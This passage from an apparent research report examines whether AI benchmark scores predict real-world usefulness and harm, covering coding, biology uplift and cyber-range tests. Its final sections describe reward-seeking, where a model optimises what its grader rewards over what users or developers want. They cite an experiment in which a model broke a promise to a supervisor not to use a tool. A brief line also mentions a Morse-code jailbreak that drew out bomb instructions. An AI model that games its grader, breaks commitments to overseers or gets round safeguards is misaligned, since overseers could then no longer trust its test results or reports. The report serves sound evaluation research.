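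That advice helps only if the team can identify the classes. In another simulation, one change in five came from an unrecorded class in which the score was weakly linked to the outcome. The method estimated the overall R-squared accurately, but 26 per cent of the shipped changes failed to help, compared with a limit of 10 per cent.

Researchers usually validate AI tests by comparing many different models, which Schultzberg calls "the extreme case" of pooling. Models differ so much in overall ability that a test can easily correlate with real usefulness across all of them. Capability proxies would have the same problem. A hacking test might separate weak models from strong ones very well but not show whether a particular safeguard made one model less useful to criminals.

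### Why the rule needs audits

Once the team starts using the rule, it runs experiments only on changes that move the score by about −3 to +3 points. It no longer learns how the changes it ships affect users, though these are the ones that can do damage. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among shipped changes.

In one of the simulations, changes that raised the score by more than 2 points brought users less and less benefit from the seventh period on, as might happen if developers found ways to improve the score without improving the product. Without audits, the team kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31 per cent of them failed to help. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs.

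The remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship, by running an experiment on each. The sample has to be random to represent all the shipped changes. When the team audited 40 per cent of them, the same kind of monitor detected the problem in 96 per cent of runs, typically after three or four periods. Audits need not delay a release, because the team can give most users the new version and keep a small group on the old one. The equivalent in medicine would be to run outcome trials for a random selection of the drugs approved on a surrogate, including those that nobody suspects.

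### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from the website Upworthy, which had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. The treatment was a different headline. The surrogate was a rating by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini of how clearly each headline conveyed what the reader would get. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked. Schultzberg excluded experiments with too few views and those from a period when the randomisation had failed, then used one pair of headlines from each of the remaining 183 experiments.

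The R-squared was 0.023, even after correction for measurement error. The threshold for adopting a headline without an experiment was 134 points, but the largest possible difference on the rating scale was 100, so the rule required an A/B test for every headline.

This is poor evidence against AI-generated scores in general, because the score and the outcome measured different things. A headline that holds back the point of the story is less clear but may attract more clicks. The pooled figure also combines ten classes of headline change, and each class had only 9 to 27 experiments, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within it. The exercise does show that the rule relied on experiments when the score had little predictive value.

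The same archive gave a more encouraging result when researchers used a language model's output as a surrogate for human readers' behaviour. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found that the raw output recovered 39 per cent of the treatment effect on real readers, and that calibrating it against human data recovered the rest. Calibration requires that a version of Prentice's condition holds and that the relationship between the model's output and human behaviour is the same in the new experiment as in the old one. Persson and colleagues conclude that, for a new kind of intervention, nobody can in general verify the result without human outcomes.

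### Why dangerous capabilities fit the mapping badly

Schultzberg's chatbot team has records of 200 past changes. Developers release major new models much less often, and each usually shares data and training methods with the one before. Two successive models from one company are therefore not independent in the way two drug trials are, and may provide little more information than one.

The outcome is also much harder to observe. A company can count solved customer problems, but successful attacks are rarer, attackers conceal their methods, and nobody can randomly assign criminals to an AI system. Researchers therefore sometimes use expert judgement instead. In a study described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts saw the hardest Cybench task a hypothetical model could solve, then estimated the probability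 that a criminal group using the model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. These estimates link a benchmark score to a probability of harm, but they are forecasts, so they can't validate the score the way outcome data would.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring real-world harm, because they measure what people achieve with the system. But the participants are usually volunteers doing an artificial task, so their performance is still a surrogate for that harm.

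*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the results of tests before release with what happens afterwards, and using the differences to improve the tests. Drug regulators do something similar when they collect reports of side effects. The comparison should work for frequent problems, such as users misunderstanding code that a model wrote. But a test for a rare harm, such as a large-scale attack, could be badly wrong for years before an incident revealed the error.

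Regulators who judge a drug by its surrogate worry most about a reading that looks too good, but when a test measures a hazard, a high score is the bad result, so the more serious error is a score that is too low. That error may lead a developer to release a model that helps people cause serious harm, whereas a score that is too high may lead it to add unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. If the replies in Schultzberg's example were answers to hacking questions, the judge would make the more serious error, scoring a 2-point rise in dangerous ability as a slight fall.

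Weak elicitation also lowers the score, which is why the AI Security Institute prioritizes avoiding underestimates. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Even thorough testers can miss something. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that was found, only after its release, to give bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code. It concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

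A rule for hazards would also need to account for the size of the harm. Schultzberg's rule limits the chance that a change fails to help, whether the result is a slight loss or a disaster. A 10 per cent limit is reasonable when the worst result is a few more unhappy customers, but it would be far too high for a change that might help someone carry out a large attack.

### Three ways a lower hazard score could mean more harm

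All three routes to the surrogate paradox have counterparts in tests for dangerous capabilities. The examples below, including their numbers, were invented for this report. In each, a developer retrains a model to make it safer and its score on a hazard test falls, but people do more harm with it.

Retraining can have a **direct effect** on the outcome, separate from its effect on the surrogate. For example, a test measures the share of dangerous questions that a model knows enough to answer. Retraining lowers that share from 40 to 30 per cent, but also lowers the share of dangerous requests the model refuses from 90 to 60 per cent. If refusals are unrelated to knowledge, the share of requests that get a usable answer rises from 4 per cent (0.40 × 0.10) to 12 per cent (0.30 × 0.40). *FUSE* (2026) gives a related reason for measuring knowledge, refusals and the harmfulness of answers separately,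 which is that none of the three scores determines the others.

**Confounding.** The test measures a model's knowledge of flaws in common software. More capable models score higher and are also more useful to attackers, mainly because they are better at planning and writing code. So across models, higher scores go with more break-ins. But attackers can look up the flaws elsewhere, while many ordinary programmers rely on the model to point them out. If the developer removes this knowledge without changing the model's general ability, the score falls, but programmers fix fewer flaws and break-ins increase.

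**A failure of transitivity.** Suppose the test measures how much help the model gives its users, of whom 90 per cent are experts and 10 per cent are novices. Retraining makes the model's answers less technical, which lowers the help score by 10 points for experts and raises it by 20 for novices, so the average falls by 7 points. The experts never needed the help, so their chance of succeeding at something dangerous stays the same. But each extra point raises a novice's chance by 0.1 percentage points, so novices become 2 percentage points more likely to succeed. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) warns that average scores can hide poor results for novices and other groups. Here the average hides an improvement for novices, which is the more dangerous error when the task is harmful. Testers could detect it by reporting the two groups separately.

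## Does a capability proxy stay valid from one model generation to the next?

Each new generation of AI models is in effect a new treatment, and developers release several a year. A test stays valid across generations if the same rise in score keeps bringing the same rise in real effect. Suppose one model gains 10 points on a coding test and its users finish 5 per cent more work, while its successor gains another 10 points but adds only 1 per cent. A forecast based on the first result would have predicted five times the actual gain.

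There are four common explanations for such a change, and each implies something different about the next model:

- Saturation: the models already pass nearly everything the test can measure, so the score levels off while their ability keeps growing.
- Contamination: test questions or their solutions got into the training data, so the score rises without a matching rise in ability.
- A changed bottleneck: the models do improve at what the test measures, but something else now limits the outcome.
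- Lag: the effect arrives later than anyone has measured it.

When the test measures a hazard, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the side of caution. Saturation hides further progress. A high score can also look harmless until a bottleneck is removed or a delayed harm occurs.

### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model writes a patch to fix each problem, and a program runs tests on the patch. Developers used the score as a standard measure of progress for more than a year, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

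OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had faulty tests that rejected working code. The problems with faulty tests therefore make up about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and a model that always wrote working code might score no more than about 84 per cent. So the best score was close to the ceiling, though it seemed to leave plenty of room for improvement. The benchmark was also contaminated, which let models raise their scores with memorised solutions. With faulty tests and memorisation both affecting scores, nobody can tell from the 6-point rise how much the models had improved.

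Even a sound test of this kind would show only that the code works, but the maintainers who run an open-source project also have to want it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models, without telling them who or what had written each patch. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and this time accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure to allow for the maintainers' strictness. On this scale, the models did 24 percentage points worse with the maintainers than on the automated tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

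The gap also seemed to widen, with the acceptance rate rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). But a widening gap doesn't by itself count against the test. If maintainers always accepted half of the patches that pass, a rise in the score from 30 to 60 per cent would raise the acceptance rate from 15 to 30 per cent. The gap would double, but each extra point on the test would still add half a point to the acceptance rate.

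It is more useful to compare each model with the one before. Anthropic's four models passed the automated tests on these numbers of problems, out of 95:

| Model | Problems passed | Maintainers' view, compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that did not solve the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable patches, but more with no fault except poor code quality |
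| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality |

Opus 4 passed 9 more problems, but almost no more of its patches were accepted. Sonnet 4.5 passed 3 more, and its code also improved in quality, which the tests could not measure. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 61 problems, about as many as these two, but wrote lower-quality code. The main difficulty seems to have shifted from making the code work to making it fit the project.

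Each step involves only a few dozen patches, so chance may explain part of the pattern. The rate at which the gap widens also depends on which models METR counts. It falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR includes only models that led the field at release. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better elicitation could fix many of the faults.

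### Do better coding models speed up developers?

METR (2026) has also measured how long real programming work takes with and without AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes an abstract describing the first trial, from early 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). At the time, the leading models could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

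An older and weaker kind of tool, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code, had done better. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* pooled three company trials in which some of the 4,867 developers received such an assistant. Developers completed 26 per cent more tasks with it (standard error 10 points). Both the tools and the developers differed from METR's, so the contrast does not show that progress in the models turned a benefit into a harm. Less experienced developers gained most in the company trials, whereas METR's developers knew their projects thoroughly and probably had less to gain from faster typing.

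METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks. AI shortened the original developers' tasks by an estimated 18 per cent, with an interval from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. For the new developers the estimate was 4 per cent shorter, with an interval from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. AI may have gone from slowing the original developers down to speeding them up within a year, but the intervals from the two trials overlap.

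METR considers the newer figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. Better tools therefore made the control condition harder to run, and the trial lost precision just when researchers needed to know whether higher scores were bringing larger effects.

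### More code, but few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is a much larger study that follows the work further towards its users. It compares more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The researchers paired each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. The tools weren't randomly assigned, so developers who adopted one just as they started a busy project could inflate the results, though the researchers matched on past activity to reduce this.

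Autocomplete raised the number of commits (recorded changes to the code) by 36 per cent and the number of releases (finished versions for users) by 10 per cent. With all three generations together, commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. The other two generations therefore added 144 percentage points to the rise in commits but only 20 to the rise in releases. A forecaster who used commits as a surrogate for releases and kept the autocomplete ratio would have predicted a 50 per cent rise in releases.

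Neither saturation nor contamination can explain this, because the study counts real activity and involves no test questions. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to a bottleneck, since people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights invented for this illustration, has the form

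output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on later stages. The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. Both X and H start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Doubling it again adds about 3.5 per cent to that, and no amount of code can raise output by more than 26 per cent in total. But if a later model took over the reviewing as well, so that X and H both doubled, output would double. A bottleneck can thus make improvements look almost worthless for several generations and then make the next improvement look like a sudden jump.

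A time lag is harder to rule out. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined and changed little in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The newest tools have also had the least time to produce results.

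### Novices in the laboratory

Tests of biological knowledge became less informative once models overtook the experts. While models did worse than experts, a low score could help developers rule out a risk, as METR (2026) explains. But in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A score that high can't rule out the risk, but it also doesn't establish that a beginner could do the work.

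Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted five laboratory tasks over eight weeks without human guidance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent in the group without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 per cent.

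The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group.

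Other studies of successive models have produced very different figures, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects:

| Models | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Controlled trial with 30 experts | No significant uplift |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Controlled trial and expert testing | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | Controlled trial and expert testing | 2.53 times |
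| Several models of 2025 | 57 novices, tasks on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Models of mid-2025 | 153 novices in a laboratory | No significant uplift on the main outcome |

The first three rows can't safely be read as a trend, because *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer studies and laboratory trials. The last two rows show why. They cover largely the same generation of models, and the type of task makes more difference than a new generation might. In the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat the control group on seven of eight sets of tasks, yet often did worse than the models working alone. So even without any laboratory work, novices often didn't get the full benefit of the models' ability.

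Saturation makes a score understate what a model can do, so it cannot explain why the laboratory trial's results fell short of forecasts. Contamination could explain the shortfall if models had learned answers to the knowledge tests, but none of these studies checked for that. Most of the evidence concerns bottlenecks. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions. People who used the models more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

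The models' own errors also mattered, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which examined the transcripts and notebooks. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. By their final attempt, however, only 29 were using materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. If better advice had put all 60 on the right track and the same 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded. That figure is probably too high, because those who chose well may also have been more skilful. But the paper found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the next rise in scores could bring more uplift than the last one did.

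Knowledge tests may not detect that improvement. Epoch AI found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reports that a later OpenAI model scored 52 per cent on a virology test, more than any of the experts who took it. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared model generations question by question. Many tasks no longer distinguished between models, but a set of difficult ones still did, and recent gains were concentrated on those. The average over all the tasks would understate those gains.

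Harder tests also suggest that models are now limited more by failing to check their plans than by a lack of knowledge. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced an acceptable laboratory plan for 27 per cent of the planning tasks. The other plans usually failed because they left out checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, and rarely because the model lacked basic knowledge. A higher score on a knowledge test would therefore not help much, but a model that learned to check its own plans could become far more useful with hardly any change in that score.

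The research itself lags behind model releases. Developers launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. By then, many users had already replaced the models tested in the trial.

### Simulated networks and real attacks

Researchers have the least outcome data in cyber security. The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the hardest range, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, December 2026). The median cost for GPT-6.2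 Astra was $168.

The hardest range therefore went from too difficult to too easy in one generation. It revealed a large change, but researchers can't fit a slope to results that are all failures or all successes, and the range can't distinguish the two Astra models from later ones. Contamination is an unlikely explanation, since the institute hadn't planted a way in that a model could have memorised, and both models did original security research. However, the conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. A company with alert defenders could have a bottleneck that the range lacked.

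Skills within cyber security don't all advance together either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. An attacker needs to do both, so a test of exploitation alone could overstate how much the model helps someone who has no flaw to exploit.

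Real attacks rose in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

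These figures cannot validate the range scores. The British agency said attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access. Open models are some months behind the best ones, so part of the rise in autumn may reflect abilities that leading models had in the spring or earlier. Any harm that the newest models make possible may not have happened yet. The agency also said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. The hardest range instead tests whether a model can break into a well-protected network.

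### Why scores that rise together are only weak evidence

A capability proxy might stay valid across model generations because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied 192 models on eight benchmarks and report that scores on safety benchmarks, which measure how models behave, are also highly correlated. If one general ability underlies most scores, a forecaster can use a few cheap tests to predict how a new model will do on an expensive one.

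Real effects have mostly moved in the same direction as scores, too. Maintainers accepted more patches from later models, each generation of coding tools raised output, and Opus 4 gave more uplift than the weaker Sonnet 4. So if a developer trains the next model much as it trained the last and the score rises, we can reasonably expect the model to be more useful, and more dangerous if misused, though the size of the increase is much less certain.

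The shared trend is weak evidence about a new kind of change, because in the past nearly everything improved at once. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make a related point about the harmless precursors that developers hope to see before a model gains a dangerous ability. If a third factor produces both the precursor and the ability, they can appear at the same time, so the precursor gives no warning.

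In an invented example, let G be a model's general ability and K its practice on material that resembles the test:

score = 10G + K

real effect = 2G

Over five generations, G rises by 1 each time and K stays at zero. The score and the effect are perfectly correlated, and each 10 points of score comes with 2 points of effect. Then a developer adds practice material that raises K by 10 and leaves G unchanged. Based on the past trend, the effect should rise by 2 points, but it doesn't change. Nobody could have found this out from the first five models, because K never varied. A new tool that made the model more useful without affecting its score would cause the opposite error.

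Comparing changes between successive generations, instead of levels, removes a steady trend that the score and the effect share. But five generations provide only four changes. Even if the changes in score and effect had a correlation of 0.9, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval would run from −0.45 to nearly 1.

Researchers can also compare models released at the same time, which removes the effect of release date. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 came out together, and the more generally capable model gave more uplift. But the two probably differ in many abilities, so this comparison can't show what would happen if a developer changed only one ability.

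## Does it stay valid across architectures, training methods and elicitation methods?

Developers have many ways to raise a model's score, and these may differ as much as two classes of cholesterol drug. (The analogy is this report's own.) The table lists the main ones, with a reason each could raise the score more than it improves performance on real tasks.

| Way of raising a score | How it works | Why real performance might not keep up |
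|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | The model learns to predict more text | The added text resembles the test |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate worked examples | It copies how good answers look without learning how to find them |
| Distillation | A stronger model writes the worked examples | The weaker model may be unable to follow the stronger one's methods |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common | The model learns what the grader accepts |
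| More computing time per answer | The model reasons for longer or makes several attempts | Users may not pay for the extra time, or can't tell which attempt is right |
| Better tools | The model can search the web or run programs | Users may not have the same tools |

Two models with equal scores can therefore differ in ability. In the earlier invented example, the score was 10G + K and the real effect was 2G, where G is general ability and K is the points gained from practice on test-like material. A model with G = 5 and K = 0 scores 50 and has a real effect of 10. A model with G = 4 and K = 10 also scores 50, but its real effect is 8.

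The most direct check would be to compare models that reached the same score in different ways on tasks that none of them has seen. The main comparisons of training methods did not match models by score, so it is hard to tell whether a gain carried over poorly or was smaller to begin with.

### Do gains from maths training carry over?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) used the same maths data to train copies of the language model Qwen3-14B, one by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning scored 17.1 points higher than fine-tuning on a programming test and 1.8 points higher on an advanced science test. On tasks that need little reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original model in nearly every case, while the fine-tuned copies did about the same or worse.

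The copy trained by reinforcement learning was also better at maths, so some of its advantage elsewhere may come from having learned more. But that can't explain why the fine-tuned copies got worse outside maths. If maths gains carried over equally well under both methods, those copies should have improved elsewhere too, only by less. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found a similar pattern across individual skills. Outside maths, the fine-tuned model improved in a few skills and fell below its starting level in others, while the model trained by reinforcement learning changed more evenly, with limited gains.

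Other studies suggest that "supervised fine-tuning" is too broad a class. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning rivals reinforcement learning on its tests if the training data are well designed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the poor transfer with a short training run but got a different result with longer training. Researchers were still studying the question in November 2026, when *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) varied the source and number of training examples. If such details decide how well a gain carries over, two fine-tuning runs can differ as much as torcetrapib and anacetrapib did. To predict the next run, a developer would then need past runs with similar data and length, and would have fewer of them.

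Training can also have side effects that the score doesn't measure. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that training on worked reasoning made models less safe, which a maths test would not have revealed. It compared this with training on the same questions and answers without the reasoning, and traced the loss of safety to the procedures that the reasoning demonstrated.

### When a better score after one stage means a worse final model

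Companies usually apply supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, often with a separate team for each. The fine-tuning team judges its work by the model's score after fine-tuning, which serves as a surrogate for the score after both stages. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this surrogate by training hundreds of models and scoring them on seven maths benchmarks. In one set of Llama models, the score after fine-tuning explained 43 per cent of the variation in the final score.

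The surrogate did worst when the first team trained on the same examples repeatedly. For Mistral-NeMo, the first score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but the final score stopped improving after two. For Qwen3, fine-tuning raised the first score substantially and lowered the final one. The Qwen3 result is close to a surrogate paradox, since higher first scores generally went with higher final scores in the Llama and Mistral models. But the outcome is only another test score, so the result doesn't show whether users would have been worse off.

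The choice of examples had a similar effect. Training on the shortest examples raised the first score faster than training on a random selection, because they resembled what the model already wrote, but it led to a significantly lower final score.

### Distilled models

Distilled models can have good average scores and still be unreliable on simple questions. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), a small distilled model, OpenThinker3-7B, beat several models from leading developers on average across a set of benchmarks. The paper also tested distilled models on six variations of a simple word problem, all of which needed the same reasoning. Every distilled reasoning model's success rate fluctuated strongly across them. Larger distilled models did better overall, so some of the weakness may come from small size. The paper does not compare these models with a model that has the same average score but learned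 without a teacher.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) compared distilled models with other reasoning models on tests of working out what other people know or believe. The distilled models did much worse on one of these tests, FANToM, and the researchers had no satisfactory explanation. The scoring may have exaggerated the difference, because a model gets credit only if it answers every question of a given type correctly. If there are five questions of a type and errors are independent, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on each question gets credit 77 per cent of the time, while one with 85 per cent accuracy gets it 44 per cent of the time.

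One possible cause is that distilled models copy the form of their teacher's reasoning without learning when to use it. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured whether models write more reasoning on problems that take people longer. The correlation between reasoning length and people's response times was 0.64 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and averaged 0.34 for its distilled students, down from 0.53 before distillation. The gap between teacher and students was only just statistically significant, and because the correlation measures effort, a student with a low correlation could still reach the right answers.

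*ReJump* (2025) shows why distillation can appear to improve a model's reasoning on one test and worsen it on another. Distilled models picked up their teachers' habits of exploring alternatives and checking their work, but also tended to overthink. As a result, a model may do worse after distillation on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but better on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations.

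### Open and closed models

The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, perform about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months.

These figures match open and closed models by score, which is the first half of the direct check. The second half would be to give each matched pair new tasks, written after both models finished training. If the open models did worse, their scores would have overstated their ability, and the gap between open and closed models would be wider than it looks.

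An open model and a closed model with identical abilities could do different amounts of harm. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and cut off attackers, but attackers can retrain their own copies of an open model, and its developer can't monitor them or cut them off. Openness therefore affects harm in a way that the hazard score doesn't measure, so a score that is acceptable for a closed model may be too high for an open one.

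### Architectures

A model's architecture is the way its computations are arranged. Kang and colleagues trained models from two families, Mistral and Qwen3, in the same way. As they added fine-tuning examples, the Mistral model's first and final scores both rose, while Qwen3's first score improved a lot but its final score stayed the same. However, the models also differ in size and in the text they were first trained on, so the difference in results may not be due to architecture.

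Training different architectures on the same text gives a cleaner comparison. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) did this with models of 8 billion parameters. One was a transformer, the usual architecture, which has direct access to every earlier word. The others used Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many standard tests but did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt, such as finding a number in a phone book. A hybrid of the two architectures beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests.

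Models with equal scores on a capability proxy made of short questions may therefore still differ in their ability to work with long documents or large programs. The study did not test dangerous abilities, and its models were small by current standards.

### How training spreads traits that nobody rewards

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common, along with anything that tends to accompany it. For example, a model might sound confident in half of its answers and be right in 60 per cent of those, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. Suppose that one step of training makes correct answers 1.2 times as frequent relative to wrong ones. Confident answers then grow by an average factor of 1.12 and the others by 1.08, so the confident share rises from 50 to 50.9 per cent, although the grader ignores tone. In symbols,

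change in trait = Cov(growth factor, trait) / mean growth factor = 0.01 / 1.10 ≈ 0.009

This is a simple form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrated the effect in a toy system where the reward depended only on an action's quality. Some actions also had a second trait, which the grader ignored. The trait became more common if it was positively correlated with quality and less common if the correlation was negative. It could not spread if no available action had it.

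Reward-seeking could undermine many tests at once. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if its users or developers want something else. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework to explain why traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

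If a developer, for example, spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts at learning the tricks of each. With 1,000 kinds of task, it gets only 10 attempts at each, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000. It can also practise useful general habits, such as checking its work, in all of them. Varied training could therefore make a model both more capable and its test results less trustworthy.

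### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so an ordinary score can't separate them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to do so:

1. They generated thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which graders prefer one style of programming and users prefer another.
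2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.
4. They took the difference between the two copies as the measure of how strongly the model follows the grader.

The documents need to contrast the grader's preferences with somebody else's, because in early trials that described only one preference, models inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, although on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

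They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's model o3, which had received no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and a fictional European law. The versions differed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the later ones weren't simply more sensitive to documents of any kind. But the increase was uneven, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main tests.

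Another experiment measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents claimed the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |

A tester whose model had learned that graders reward honesty would conclude that further training had made it more honest. But when the model had learned the opposite, the late version broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one. Which version looks more honest therefore depends on what each has learned about graders, and testers usually don't know that. The rates of broken promises aren't good estimates of honesty in real use, because both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate, probably by making honesty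 more prominent.

Reward-seeking also increased in two models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, but by very different amounts. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

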